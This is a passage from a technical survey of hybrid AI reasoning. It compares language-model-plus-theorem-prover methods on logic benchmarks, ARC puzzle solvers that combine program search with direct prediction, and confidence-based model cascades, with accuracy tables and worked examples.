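In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) reran Logic-LM and LINC as baselines for their own method, which consults the prover only after the language model. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They ran Logic-LM with its fallback on and self-refinement off. They had to change its original prompts slightly because newer models tended to solve the puzzle when asked only to translate it.

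They added a fourth dataset, ProverQA, to FOLIO, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. A language model generated the ProverQA puzzles, and a prover checked the answers. Puzzles in the hard version have about 18 premises and need six to nine reasoning steps. The table gives mean accuracy over the five models, in percent.

| Dataset | Logic-LM | Chain-of-thought | Difference | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 83.1 | 80.9 | 2.2 | 78.0 |
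| ProverQA | 73.9 | 65.0 | 8.9 | 64.8 |
| ProofWriter | 81.6 | 87.0 | −5.4 | 96.4 |
| PrOntoQA | 97.8 | 99.5 | −1.7 | 100.0 |

Logic-LM outscored chain-of-thought with all five models on FOLIO and ProverQA. On ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, it did so only with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the lowest chain-of-thought score on both. This fits the gain formula, since a solver can add more when the general model is weak.

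The difference on FOLIO is only about four of the 182 puzzles for each model, and Canoğlu and Qara don't report a significance test for it. Logic-LM's fallback also uses its own chain-of-thought prompt, which may do better or worse than the one tested alone, so the differences in the table don't exactly measure the gain from adding a solver. The 8.9-point difference on ProverQA is harder to explain by the prompt alone.

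The losses on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA are probably due more to Pyke than to trying a solver first. Logic-LM uses Pyke for these two datasets and Prover9 for the other two. LINC uses Prover9 throughout, and it scored 96.4 percent on the same ProofWriter puzzles with the same language models. LINC's formulas also ran more consistently than Logic-LM's, but it scored 9.1 points lower than Logic-LM on ProverQA.

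These models also reason more before they answer than GPT-4 did in 2023. When Canoğlu and Qara asked them for only the answer, the mean score was 80.0 percent on FOLIO and 65.4 percent on ProverQA, about the same as with chain-of-thought. On ProverQA, Logic-LM therefore outperformed models that were already using their own reasoning settings. Most of the five models are small or fast versions, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

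### Checking the translation before using it

A stricter test could make the system abstain when a formula runs but has the wrong meaning. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses the English Resource Grammar for such a test. Its program parses the original sentence with the grammar, converts each possible reading into a logical formula, and certifies the translation if Z3 finds the language model's formula equivalent to any of them. The grammar therefore doesn't have to choose the best reading, a task that was a weakness of ACE.

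Clark and Katz then let a solver answer only the puzzles in which every premise and the question itself had a certified translation. They tested this on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and a similar dataset called RuleTaker, with translations from three small language models. Every answer the solver gave was correct, but it answered only 25.5 to 70.2 percent of the puzzles. When it instead used the first translation that compiled, as Logic-LM does in effect, 85.2 to 98.6 percent of its answers were correct.

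On ProofWriter, the certified system answered 25.5 percent of the puzzles. The system that accepted any working formula answered about 90 percent and got 85.2 percent of those right. Suppose each had a fallback that was right 87 percent of the time on any group of puzzles. The certified hybrid would score about 90 percent, 3 points more than the fallback alone. The other hybrid would score about 85 percent, 2 points less than the fallback alone, even though its solver would answer more than three times as many puzzles.

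This approach has so far worked on simple, regular English. Clark and Katz did not test it on FOLIO, and they had to configure the conversion from grammar to logic for each dataset. Even on ProofWriter, the program certified only 78 percent of the correct reference translations and abstained on the rest, because it couldn't convert some constructions or finish searching the possible parses. If even one premise lacks a certificate, the whole puzzle goes to the fallback.

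## Logical inference with the language model first and the prover second

Logic-LM runs the solver first and uses written reasoning only if the formulas fail to run. Canoğlu and Qara's method, Hybrid Reasoning, reverses the order. A language model first tries to solve each problem in ordinary English and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain". A theorem prover then tries to settle the problems that the model labeled uncertain.

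"Uncertain" is a valid answer to these problems, and in three of the four datasets it is right about a third of the time. But Hybrid Reasoning treats it as a sign that the model may have missed a proof. In the gain formula, the language model is now the precise system, with "true" and "false" as its answers and "uncertain" as its abstention. The prover handles the problems that the language model labels "uncertain". Unlike a general model, the prover may fail to reach an answer, in which case the final answer remains "uncertain".

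### One problem in three stages

One ProofWriter problem has 14 premises and asks whether Bob is green. These are the premises that matter:

- Bob is cold, and Bob is red.
- If someone is cold, then they are smart.
- Smart people are furry.
- Furry, red people are big.
- Big people are kind.
- If someone is kind and big, then they are not green.

Bob is therefore not green, and the right answer is "false".

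In the first stage, the language model, here Grok 4.3, writes a proof tree. This is a list of claims, each with the premises or earlier claims that support it, followed by a verdict. Grok's tree had one claim, that Bob is smart because he is cold. Its verdict was "uncertain", on the grounds that nothing connected Bob to being green or not green.

The second stage checks each claim separately. The language model translates the claim and its listed support into formulas, and Prover9 tries to derive the claim from the support. The claim "Bob is smart", for example, passes. The system drops any claim that fails but doesn't count the failure against the model's verdict, because the translation may be wrong. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) treats failed checks on human-written reasoning the same way.

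The third stage runs because the verdict was "uncertain". The prover tries to derive "Bob is green" from the premises and the checked claim, and fails. It then tries "Bob is not green", succeeds, and changes the answer to "false". If Grok had answered "true" or "false" in the first stage, the system would have returned that verdict unchanged.

Grok's one step turned out to be unnecessary, since the translated premises were enough to prove that Bob is not green.

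### Results on 817 problems

Canoğlu and Qara tested the method on 182 problems from FOLIO, 225 from ProofWriter, 210 from the hard version of ProverQA and 200 from PrOntoQA. They ran each problem with the same five language models as in the Logic-LM rerun, for a total of 4,085 runs. The table gives mean accuracy in percent. "Prover alone" translates the whole problem at once and returns whatever Prover9 finds.

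| Dataset | Model's first verdict | Hybrid Reasoning | Prover alone | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 82.3 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 83.1 |
| ProverQA | 65.0 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 73.9 |
| ProofWriter | 87.4 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 81.6 |
| PrOntoQA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 |

Hybrid Reasoning beat Logic-LM by an average of 5.3 points on FOLIO (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 8.5) and 4.9 on ProverQA (2.4 to 7.3). It did better with each of the five models on both datasets, but after correction for multiple tests, only the lead with GPT-5 Nano on FOLIO was significant. On ProofWriter, the prover alone did about as well as the full method.

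The prover changed 378 verdicts. It corrected 326, made 19 correct ones wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 33 cases. Its new answer was right 98 percent of the time on ProofWriter, 90 percent on FOLIO and 78 percent on ProverQA. It raised accuracy most on ProverQA, despite the lower success rate, because it intervened most often there, in 19 percent of runs.

Weaker models benefited most. On ProofWriter, the prover added 24.0 points to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score and only 1.8 to DeepSeek V4 Flash's. With the prover, the five models scored within five points of each other on every dataset. A model that rarely stops early would probably gain little.

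### Models that stop too early

The models' "true" and "false" verdicts were much more reliable than their "uncertain" verdicts. The percentages below follow from Canoğlu and Qara's counts.

| Dataset | Share answered "true" or "false" | Correct among those | Correct among "uncertain", before the prover | Correct on the same problems, after the prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 55 | 91 | 72 | 85 |
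| ProofWriter | 54 | 99.7 | 73 | 93 |
| ProverQA | 38 | 91 | 49 | 71 |

When the right answer was "true" or "false", the models gave the opposite answer at most 3.1 percent of the time on any dataset. They answered "uncertain" in 19 to 47 percent of cases.

The steps the models did propose were mostly sound, with 93 percent passing the prover's check. On ProverQA, proof trees averaged 4.9 steps when the models wrongly answered "uncertain" and 8.7 when they correctly answered "true" or "false". On ProofWriter, the models wrongly abstained on 2 percent of the problems that needed one step and on about a quarter of those that needed three to five. As with Logic-LM, the prover helped more when proofs were longer.

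Larger models also stop early on longer problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested whether eight reasoning models could tell if a statement was provable from rules and facts written in Prolog, a logic programming language. Half of the statements were provable, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. On proofs deeper than ten steps, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whatever the right answer was. At 22 steps, DeepSeek wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. GPT-5.5 did best overall, but its accuracy fell to 67 percent at 20 steps.

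The deepest of these problems were also about 62,000 tokens long, and the output limit may have lowered the models' accuracy somewhat. A Prolog interpreter solves even the largest in half a second. Because the problems are already in a formal language, they don't need a translation that could introduce errors, so there is no reason to try a language model first. The case for Hybrid Reasoning's order depends on the problem being in English.

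### What the gate and the step checks contribute

Canoğlu and Qara tested the system without the gate, the rule that stops the prover from overturning "true" and "false" verdicts. Of 2,500 such verdicts, the prover confirmed 2,412, overturned 13 and did neither for the other 75. Seven of the 13 changes made a right answer wrong and three made a wrong answer right, a net loss of four correct answers.

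The gate keeps some mistakes that the step checks had exposed. In one FOLIO problem, the premises place Beijing in northern China, and the question is whether it is in southern China. The model answered "false", but the official answer is "uncertain" because no premise rules out Beijing being in both. The prover rejected the step from "northern" to "not southern", but the gate kept the verdict. In 58 of the 83 wrong "true" and "false" verdicts across FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProverQA, the final link to the conclusion had failed its check or the model had never supplied it. A failed final link might therefore be a useful second reason to distrust a verdict, though Canoğlu and Qara did not test such a rule.

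They also varied what the prover could use in the third stage, with the gate in place:

| Available to the prover | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises only | 293 | 12 | 90.3 |
| Premises and all proposed steps | 306 | 89 | 88.8 |
| Premises and checked steps | 326 | 19 | 91.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the prover try the original problem. Adding checked steps raises accuracy a little further on FOLIO and ProverQA but lowers it slightly on ProofWriter. Adding unchecked steps gives worse results than adding none, because a false step lets the prover reach conclusions that the premises don't support. In 72 of the 89 cases where a correct verdict was lost, the prover had been given at least one step that failed its check.

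The checks take a lot of computation for a gain of 0.7 points over premises alone. The models proposed 4.4 steps per problem on the three harder datasets, and each step needs its own translation and prover call. The final answer depends on these checks only when the verdict is "uncertain", so running them only in that case could save computation without changing the answers.

### Proofs from contradictory premises

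Of the 52 changes that ended in a wrong answer, 41 came from contradictory formulas. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a prover that receives contradictory premises can prove whatever it tries first.

One ProverQA problem asks whether Michelle is creative. Under one premise, people can express themselves if they either think outside the box or bring joy to adults. ProverQA uses "either ... or" to mean exactly one of the two, but GPT-5 Nano's translation also allowed both. According to the other premises, Michelle does both but can't express herself. This is consistent with the original rule, which doesn't apply to her. Under the translated rule, she must be able to express herself, which contradicts the premises. From this contradiction, the prover "proved" that she is creative, although the right answer is "false".

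The system tries the original statement before its negation, so all 41 of these errors became "true". Another 28 answers came from contradictory formulas but were right by luck. If the system refused to change a verdict when the formulas were contradictory, the precision of its changes on ProverQA would rise from 78 to 96 percent. Accuracy would fall by 1.5 points, because the system would lose 27 lucky answers and regain only about 11 correct "uncertain" verdicts. This drop reflects the test's scoring more than a fault in the safeguard, since the test gives credit for lucky answers even though they don't help a user who needs a real proof.

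*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly checks whether all the premises can be true together before it tests the claim and its negation. It also distinguishes a claim that the premises allow but do not imply from a timeout or a malformed formula, both of which Hybrid Reasoning leaves as "uncertain".

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a different test for formal mathematics. The checker replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, so the hypotheses are probably contradictory. A theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals prompted this test. Its formal version had seemed faithful when translated back into ordinary language, but two of its hypotheses couldn't both hold.

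### Reading "not proved" as an answer

The prover-alone baseline answers "uncertain" unless it can prove exactly one of the statement and its negation. Its results on FOLIO show the cost of treating a failed search as an answer:

| Answer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| False | 98.8 | 61.9 |
| Uncertain | 66.6 | 96.3 |

When the prover answered "false", it was almost always right, but it found only 62 percent of the false statements. It labeled most of the statements it failed to prove or refute "uncertain", so a third of its "uncertain" answers were wrong. Olausson and colleagues had seen the same imbalance in LINC with GPT-4.

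A failed search may mean that the statement doesn't follow or, as in LINC's puzzle about Harry, that the translation lost a necessary fact. In one ProverQA problem, the task is to decide whether a snake called Forest can survive in harsh environments. The proof requires the rule that stealthy or agile snakes are adaptable. Forest is carnivorous according to the premises, which also cover what would follow if he were a "carnivorous snake", but no premise explicitly makes him a snake. A human reader assumes he is one. GPT-5 Nano's translation limited the rule to snakes, so the prover couldn't use it. GPT-5 Nano had also stopped after two steps, and Hybrid Reasoning returned "uncertain" when the right answer was "true".

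Treating "not proved" as an abstention avoids much of this loss. A version of Hybrid Reasoning with no gate and no proposed steps comes close to testing this. The prover works from the premises alone, and the language model's verdict stands wherever the prover finds no proof. This version scored 86.9 percent on FOLIO, against 77.5 for the prover alone, and 76.7 on ProverQA, against 71.5. The comparison isn't exact, because the third stage makes its own translation and can prove a compound statement in parts.

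On ProofWriter, the same change added only 0.3 points. Its short, regular sentences lose little in translation, and 92 percent of the prover's "uncertain" answers were already right. A failed proof is weaker evidence about the original problem when the translation loses more information.

### Which component should go first

Without the gate, Hybrid Reasoning works almost exactly like a fallback hybrid that runs the prover first, since any proof decides the answer and the model's verdict is used only when there is no proof. The order made almost no difference with checked steps, where this version averaged 90.9 percent over the four datasets, against 91.0 percent with the gate.

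Order can only matter on inputs where both components commit to an answer. Let b be the share of such inputs, and let p₁ and p₂ be the two components' accuracies on them. Then:

accuracy with component 1 first − accuracy with component 2 first = b·(p₁ − p₂)

The model and the prover both committed to an answer in 2,425 of the 4,085 runs, and they disagreed in only 13. The model was right four more times than the prover, a difference of 0.1 points over all runs.

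Hybrid Reasoning's lead over Logic-LM therefore probably has little to do with the order of the two methods. If its formulas run but yield no proof, Logic-LM answers "uncertain" without having the language model reason about the problem. Hybrid Reasoning combines the two methods on exactly these problems.

Order matters more when components often disagree. In *A Multi-Pass Sieve for Coreference Resolution*, Raghunathan, Lee and colleagues used seven rule-based models in sequence to decide which phrases in a text refer to the same thing. They ran the most precise model first and let each model decline a case. The first model linked only identical phrases and had 97 percent precision but 15 percent recall. After all seven, precision was 80 percent and recall was 51 percent. The sequence scored one to four F1 points higher than a single model that used the same evidence at once. Running the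 most precise component first is a sensible rule, provided that precision is compared on inputs both components answer.

The second component needs to be good at the problems the first leaves unsolved. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared GPT-4o's written reasoning with programs GPT-4o wrote for a solver. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the solver raised accuracy from 28.2 to 71.7 percent. On EntailmentBank, where the reasoning often depends on unstated knowledge, it lowered accuracy from 81.8 to 27.4 percent. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the contrast helps explain why a prover suits Hybrid Reasoning, where the unsolved problems often need a longer search through facts stated in the premises. A prover would help much less if the model had stopped because it lacked a fact.

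The second component has no such advantage in CascadeMind, a system for judging which of two stories is more like a third (Kawada and Holyoak, 2026, *CascadeMind at SemEval-2026 Task 4*). The system collects eight votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash and accepts an answer that gets at least seven. Otherwise it collects 24 more votes and takes the majority. Only a tie goes to a symbolic program, which compares the stories' vocabulary, structure, overall meaning, emotional arc and sequence of events.

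The symbolic program was right on 11 of 18 ties, or 61 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. Although the program was symbolic, it was still vulnerable to distribution shift. It scored 99.5 percent on artificial stories like those used to set its weights, but only 57.0 percent on the real development set and 60.5 percent on the real test set when it judged every case.

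Adding the program did not change CascadeMind's accuracy, which stayed at 81.0 percent on a development sample of 100 cases. Only five of those cases ended in a tie, so even a perfect tiebreaker would have gained, on average, 2.5 points more than a coin flip. In Hybrid Reasoning, the models left 62 percent of ProverQA problems as "uncertain", and about half of those had a definite answer for the prover to find.

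## ARC puzzles: program search first, direct prediction second

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) comes with a few solved examples, so a system can test a candidate program for the puzzle's rule by checking whether it reproduces them. This is a better test than whether a theorem prover can run a formula, since a formula that runs can still misstate the English. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a fallback hybrid that uses the solved examples this way in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. The hybrid searches for a program that passes, and if it finds none, a neural network predicts the answer directly.

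### What an ARC task asks

François Chollet published ARC in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns to solve new problems. Each task shows pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, then apply it to a new input. A task has at least two example pairs and usually about three, the grids are up to 30 by 30 cells with ten possible colors, and the solver gets two tries per test input (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

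The rules involve objects, symmetry, counting and similar ideas, but no language or factual knowledge. Every task has its own rule, so a system can't prepare by learning the rules of earlier tasks. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, to distinguish it from two successors.

### Two ways to produce the grid

Li and colleagues call their first approach induction. A language model writes a Python program that should turn each example input into its output, and the computer then runs it on the test input. In the second approach, transduction, a language model reads the examples and the test input and writes the output grid itself, without stating a rule.

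Both models started as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. To train them, Li and colleagues wrote programs for 100 ARC training tasks, and later for 60 more. Each program came with an English description and a second program that generated random input grids. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini recombined these into up to 400,000 new puzzles. One copy of Llama learned to write the program behind each puzzle, and the other learned to write the output grid.

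The hybrid then handles a task as follows:

- The induction model writes a fixed number of programs, and the computer runs each one on the example inputs.
- The system discards every program that gets any example wrong.
- If any programs survive, the system returns what they produce for the test input.
- If none survive, it returns the transduction model's most probable grid.

Program search with this filter is the precise system, and it abstains when no sampled program reproduces all the examples. The transduction model is the general model.

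### A program that fits the examples but fails the test

In this small invented task, a dot is a black cell and each digit is a color:

```
   Example 1            Example 2            Test input
. . .     . . .      . . .     . . .         . . 2
. 3 .  →  3 3 3      5 . .  →  5 5 5         . . .
. . .     . . .      . . .     . . .         . . .
```

The intended rule is to extend the colored cell across its row, so the right answer has a top row of 2s. Suppose the induction model writes three programs:

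| Program | Fits both examples? | Output for the test input |
|---|---|---|
| A: fill the colored cell's row | Yes | Top row of 2s |
| B: draw a middle row in the cell's color on an empty grid | Yes | Middle row of 2s |
| C: fill the colored cell's column | No | Discarded |

The filter removes C but keeps B, because the colored cell happens to be in the middle row in both examples. If the model had written only programs like C, the system would have abstained and used the direct prediction.

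Li and colleagues show real programs with the same flaw. One recolored a shape according to how many cells it had, with cut-offs at 10, 20 and 30. Another looked only for five-by-five blocks of a single color. Both fitted every example but failed on the test input. In all, about 9 percent of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong on the test input.

Voting among the surviving programs removes some of these mistakes. Li and colleagues picked surviving programs at random in their early experiments, but in the later ones they submitted the two outputs that the surviving programs produced most often. About half of the wrong programs came from tasks where most surviving programs still gave the right output, so the vote would rank that output first.

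This filter is stricter than the one in Logic-LM, which accepts any formula that runs. A program passes only if it produces several whole grids with every cell correct. The filter is still weaker than formal verification, which aims to prove a program correct for every permitted input.

### Results on the validation tasks

Li and colleagues tested several versions on ARC's 400 public validation tasks, counting a task as solved if either of two attempts was correct. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the gain in percentage points. Test-time training means briefly training the direct predictor on the new tasks' examples, using each example in turn as a practice test.

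| Version | Programs sampled per task | Program search | Direct prediction | Hybrid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 puzzles, GPT-4o-mini descriptions | 2,048 | 11.07 | 13.50 | 19.50 | 6.00 |
| 100,000 puzzles, GPT-4 descriptions | 2,048 | 18.78 | 15.25 | 26.50 | 11.25 |
| 200,000 puzzles | 10,000 | 30.50 | 19.25 | 37.50 | 18.25 |
| 200,000 puzzles, test-time training | 10,000 | 30.50 | 29.75 | 43.25 | 13.50 |
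| 400,000 puzzles, test-time training and reranking | 20,000 | 38.00 | 43.00 | 56.75 | 13.75 |

Reranking, in the last row, means voting among the direct predictor's answers. The system swaps the puzzle's colors or flips it across its diagonal, predicts an answer for each version, reverses the change in each answer, and ranks the most common grid highest.

The best hybrid solved 227 tasks, while direct prediction alone solved 172 and program search alone solved 152. Its score of 56.75 percent was close to the average person's 60.2 percent but far below the best human score of nearly 98 percent.

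Improving the general model helped the hybrid less than it helped the general model alone. With 200,000 puzzles, test-time training raised direct prediction by 10.5 points but the hybrid by 5.75. The other 4.75 points probably came from tasks where a surviving program already supplied the hybrid's answer.

### Why the two approaches solve different tasks

Two neural networks will solve somewhat different tasks if their training starts from different random numbers. To test whether this explained the difference between induction and transduction, Li and colleagues trained many models of each kind from different random starting points and compared the tasks they solved. Models of the same kind agreed strongly with each other, but there was no such agreement between the two kinds. Some tasks therefore suit programs and others suit direct prediction, regardless of the random starting point.

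The type of task explains much of the difference. On ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each isolate one idea, programs did better at counting, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Counting takes one line of Python, but "more horizontal" is hard to define exactly for every shape.

Programs are also better at combining several ideas. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes this to exact execution, since errors build up when one approximation feeds into another, making chained rules unreliable. If a network performed each of five steps correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole sequence right only 77 percent of the time, whereas a correct five-step program would get it right every time.

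### Why two tries blur the gain formula

The gain formula assumes one answer per input, but ARC allows two and requires only one to be correct. If all the surviving programs produce the same grid, the second answer is left unused. A hybrid that gives it to the direct predictor can solve a covered task even when the programs are wrong, so its accuracy on covered tasks can exceed the programs' precision. The 9 percent figure can't replace the missing precision either, because it is a share of programs rather than tasks, and one task can have hundreds of surviving programs.

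A rough estimate is still possible if both tries come from the same approach. Programs were right on 152 covered tasks, so the best hybrid's gain of 55 tasks would mean that direct prediction was right on 97 covered tasks. If the programs' precision was between 80 and 100 percent, direct prediction was right on about 51 to 64 percent of covered tasks and 30 to 36 percent of uncovered ones.

So the tasks that programs could solve were also easier for direct prediction, as on GeoQuery. The gain was still large, because direct prediction failed on more than a third of those tasks.

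### The search budget as a control on coverage

NQG's coverage is fixed once its grammar is complete. Program search can cover more tasks simply by sampling more programs. Let q be the chance that a single sampled program fits all of a task's examples. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of B programs fits is:

1 − (1 − q)^B

| Chance per program (q) | 100 programs | 1,000 programs | 10,000 programs |
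|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Sampling ten times as many programs has the same effect as making a suitable program ten times as likely on each try. If a test has similar numbers of tasks at each level of difficulty, each tenfold increase adds about the same number of covered tasks. This fits *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, in which Trelis describes accuracy as growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, up to a ceiling. The model almost never writes a suitable program for the tasks beyond that ceiling.

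More search can also turn a useful abstention into a wrong answer. Suppose the model never finds the right program for a task, but one in 10,000 of the programs it samples fits the examples by accident. The chance of accepting such a program is about 4 percent with 384 samples and about 86 percent with 20,000. When the hybrid accepts one, it ignores a direct prediction that might have been right.

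Li and colleagues found that program search solved more tasks almost every time they raised the search budget, so false fits did not cancel the benefit. But this result is for program search alone. In a hybrid, extra search helps only if the newly accepted programs are right more often than direct prediction would have been on the same tasks.

### A smaller gain on a harder test

The full system was too expensive to run on ARC's private test set, which the contest platform Kaggle hosts. Li and colleagues therefore made a reduced version with no test-time training and fewer than 400 programs per task. They ran it on both sets, with these results in percent:

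| Test set | Program search | Direct prediction | Hybrid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public validation | 14 | 32.25 | 36.5 | 4.25 |
| Private test | 4 | 18 | 19 | 1 |

This result is a counterexample to the idea that fallback hybrids gain most under harder conditions. On the private tasks, the general model lost 44 percent of its score, but program search lost 71 percent, so the search had fewer opportunities to correct the general model's mistakes. The hybrid's remaining one-point lead is small enough to be due to chance.

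The limited budget is a likely cause. If the private tasks needed longer or less familiar programs, each sample would have been less likely to succeed, and a few hundred samples would often have produced no program that fitted. More false fits could also have contributed, since the 4 percent score reflects both coverage and precision. It is unknown whether 20,000 programs per task would have restored the gain.

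A short search also tends to find programs for tasks that the general model can already solve. By the same rough estimate, direct prediction solved about three-quarters as many covered tasks as program search did, on both test sets. In the full system, it solved less than two-thirds as many, even though that system's direct predictor was much stronger.

### Program search and direct prediction since 2024

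Akyürek and colleagues soon built a better hybrid. They kept the program search from Li and colleagues' hybrid and improved the test-time training of its direct predictor. The new hybrid scored 61.9 percent on the validation tasks, compared with 47.1 percent without either of Li and colleagues' models.

Direct prediction did better in the next contest, which used ARC-AGI-2, an early 2025 release with the same format but more complex tasks. The top three entries all relied on test-time training, and the winner, NVARC, scored 24.03 percent. NVIDIA explains that heavy reasoning would not fit into the contest's time limit, so the team used it beforehand to create training puzzles. During the test, the models only had to recognize and adapt patterns, not run a full program search. *Solution Summary*, by Barbadillo (ironbar), describes an attempt to combine test-time training with program synthesis,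 which came fifth with 6.53 percent.

Program search did much better outside the contest's hardware limits, in a form that Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. A large commercial model proposes a solution, the system tests it on the examples, and the results guide the next attempt. Pang's system evolves Python programs and builds a library of reusable parts. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, a 2026 study, lists the scores of Pang's system as 77.1 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

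Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* replaces Python with English instructions, which the model Grok-4 both writes and carries out. This method scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. English can describe a fuzzy perceptual rule that would be awkward in code, but the model doesn't execute English as exactly as a computer runs Python, so instructions that work on the examples may still go wrong on the test input.

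The company Poetiq returned to code. Its system, described in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, has a model write a program, runs and checks it, has the model repair any errors, and uses several independent runs to produce the final answer. Chollet and colleagues verified that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. In February 2026, the AI company Imbue (2026) reached 95 percent by evolving code with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the weaker Kimi K2.5, its method scored 2.8 times as high as the model alone.

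These systems still check candidates against the given examples, but they use the result differently. Li and colleagues' hybrid passes the task to another model when its search fails, whereas a refinement loop keeps the same model on the task and uses the failed program mainly as information for the next attempt.

By mid-2026, the strongest models no longer needed an outer search to do well. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A precise system placed in front of it could add at most 9.6 points on ARC-AGI-2.

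Offline systems caught up in the 2026 contest, whose organizers announced the results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and that Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model entry won with 91.25 percent. The winning entry used open-source AI without internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

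Some cheaper systems still combine a separate program search with direct prediction. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program search that uses no neural network. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, taking about 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53 percent on Kaggle, about 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score in 2025. The two scores may come from different sets of tasks, so the true gain could be larger or smaller. Still, the result suggests that even a weak program search can improve on a direct predictor that fails on three tasks in four.

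### ARC-AGI-3: no examples to check against

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the number of actions a skilled first-time human player needed, divided by the number the AI needed, then squared, with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores only 1 percent, so blind trial and error is nearly worthless.

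All the leading models scored below 1 percent at launch. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led in December with 81.2 percent under the standard test conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent under those conditions and 100 percent with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

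An ARC-AGI-3 game has no solved examples for filtering programs in advance. A player can create examples by playing, since a program that models the game should reproduce every move and result so far. Several strong entries use code. In the paper that won first place in the 2026 contest, a model gets a complete record of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code. Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, had earlier won a milestone prize with an agent that plays by writing and running Python.

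Another milestone entry reverses the order of Li and colleagues' hybrid. According to ARC Prize, a language model chooses the actions, while hard-coded rules direct fallback and exploratory clicks toward small, button-like shapes in rare colors.

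## Cascades that hand over on low confidence

A parser, a theorem prover or a program search can return no result, which signals a hybrid to use its fallback. An image classifier or a language model always returns an answer, so a cascade that starts with one needs another signal. Usually, the cascade discards the first answer and runs the second model when the first model's confidence score is below a threshold.

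Most of these cascades exist to save computation, so the first model is smaller than the second and usually weaker. The gain formula still works if we count the inputs that the first model keeps as covered. But the gain over the second model alone is usually slightly negative, which the designer accepts in order to run the larger model less often.

### The optimal deferral rule

Suppose the first model has just classified an image. Let q₁ be the chance that its answer is right and q₂ the chance that the second model's answer would be right. Let k be the cost of running the second model, measured in mistakes, so that k = 0.05 means that 20 extra runs are as bad as one mistake. The expected cost of each choice is:

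- keep the first answer: 1 − q₁
- hand over: 1 − q₂ + k

Handing over is better when 1 − q₂ + k is less than 1 − q₁, which simplifies to:

q₂ − q₁ > k

The decision on one image doesn't affect the others, so choosing the option with the lower loss for each image minimizes the total loss. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a two-model cascade.

An ordinary cascade uses only the first model's confidence, which is at best an estimate of q₁. Three invented images show what this leaves out, with k = 0.05:

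| Image | q₁ | q₂ | q₂ − q₁ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Keep |
| Distant bird | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 | Hand over |
| Badly blurred photo | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 | Keep |

No threshold on q₁ handles all three correctly. Any threshold high enough to hand over the bird also hands over the blurred photo, on which the second model would hardly do better.

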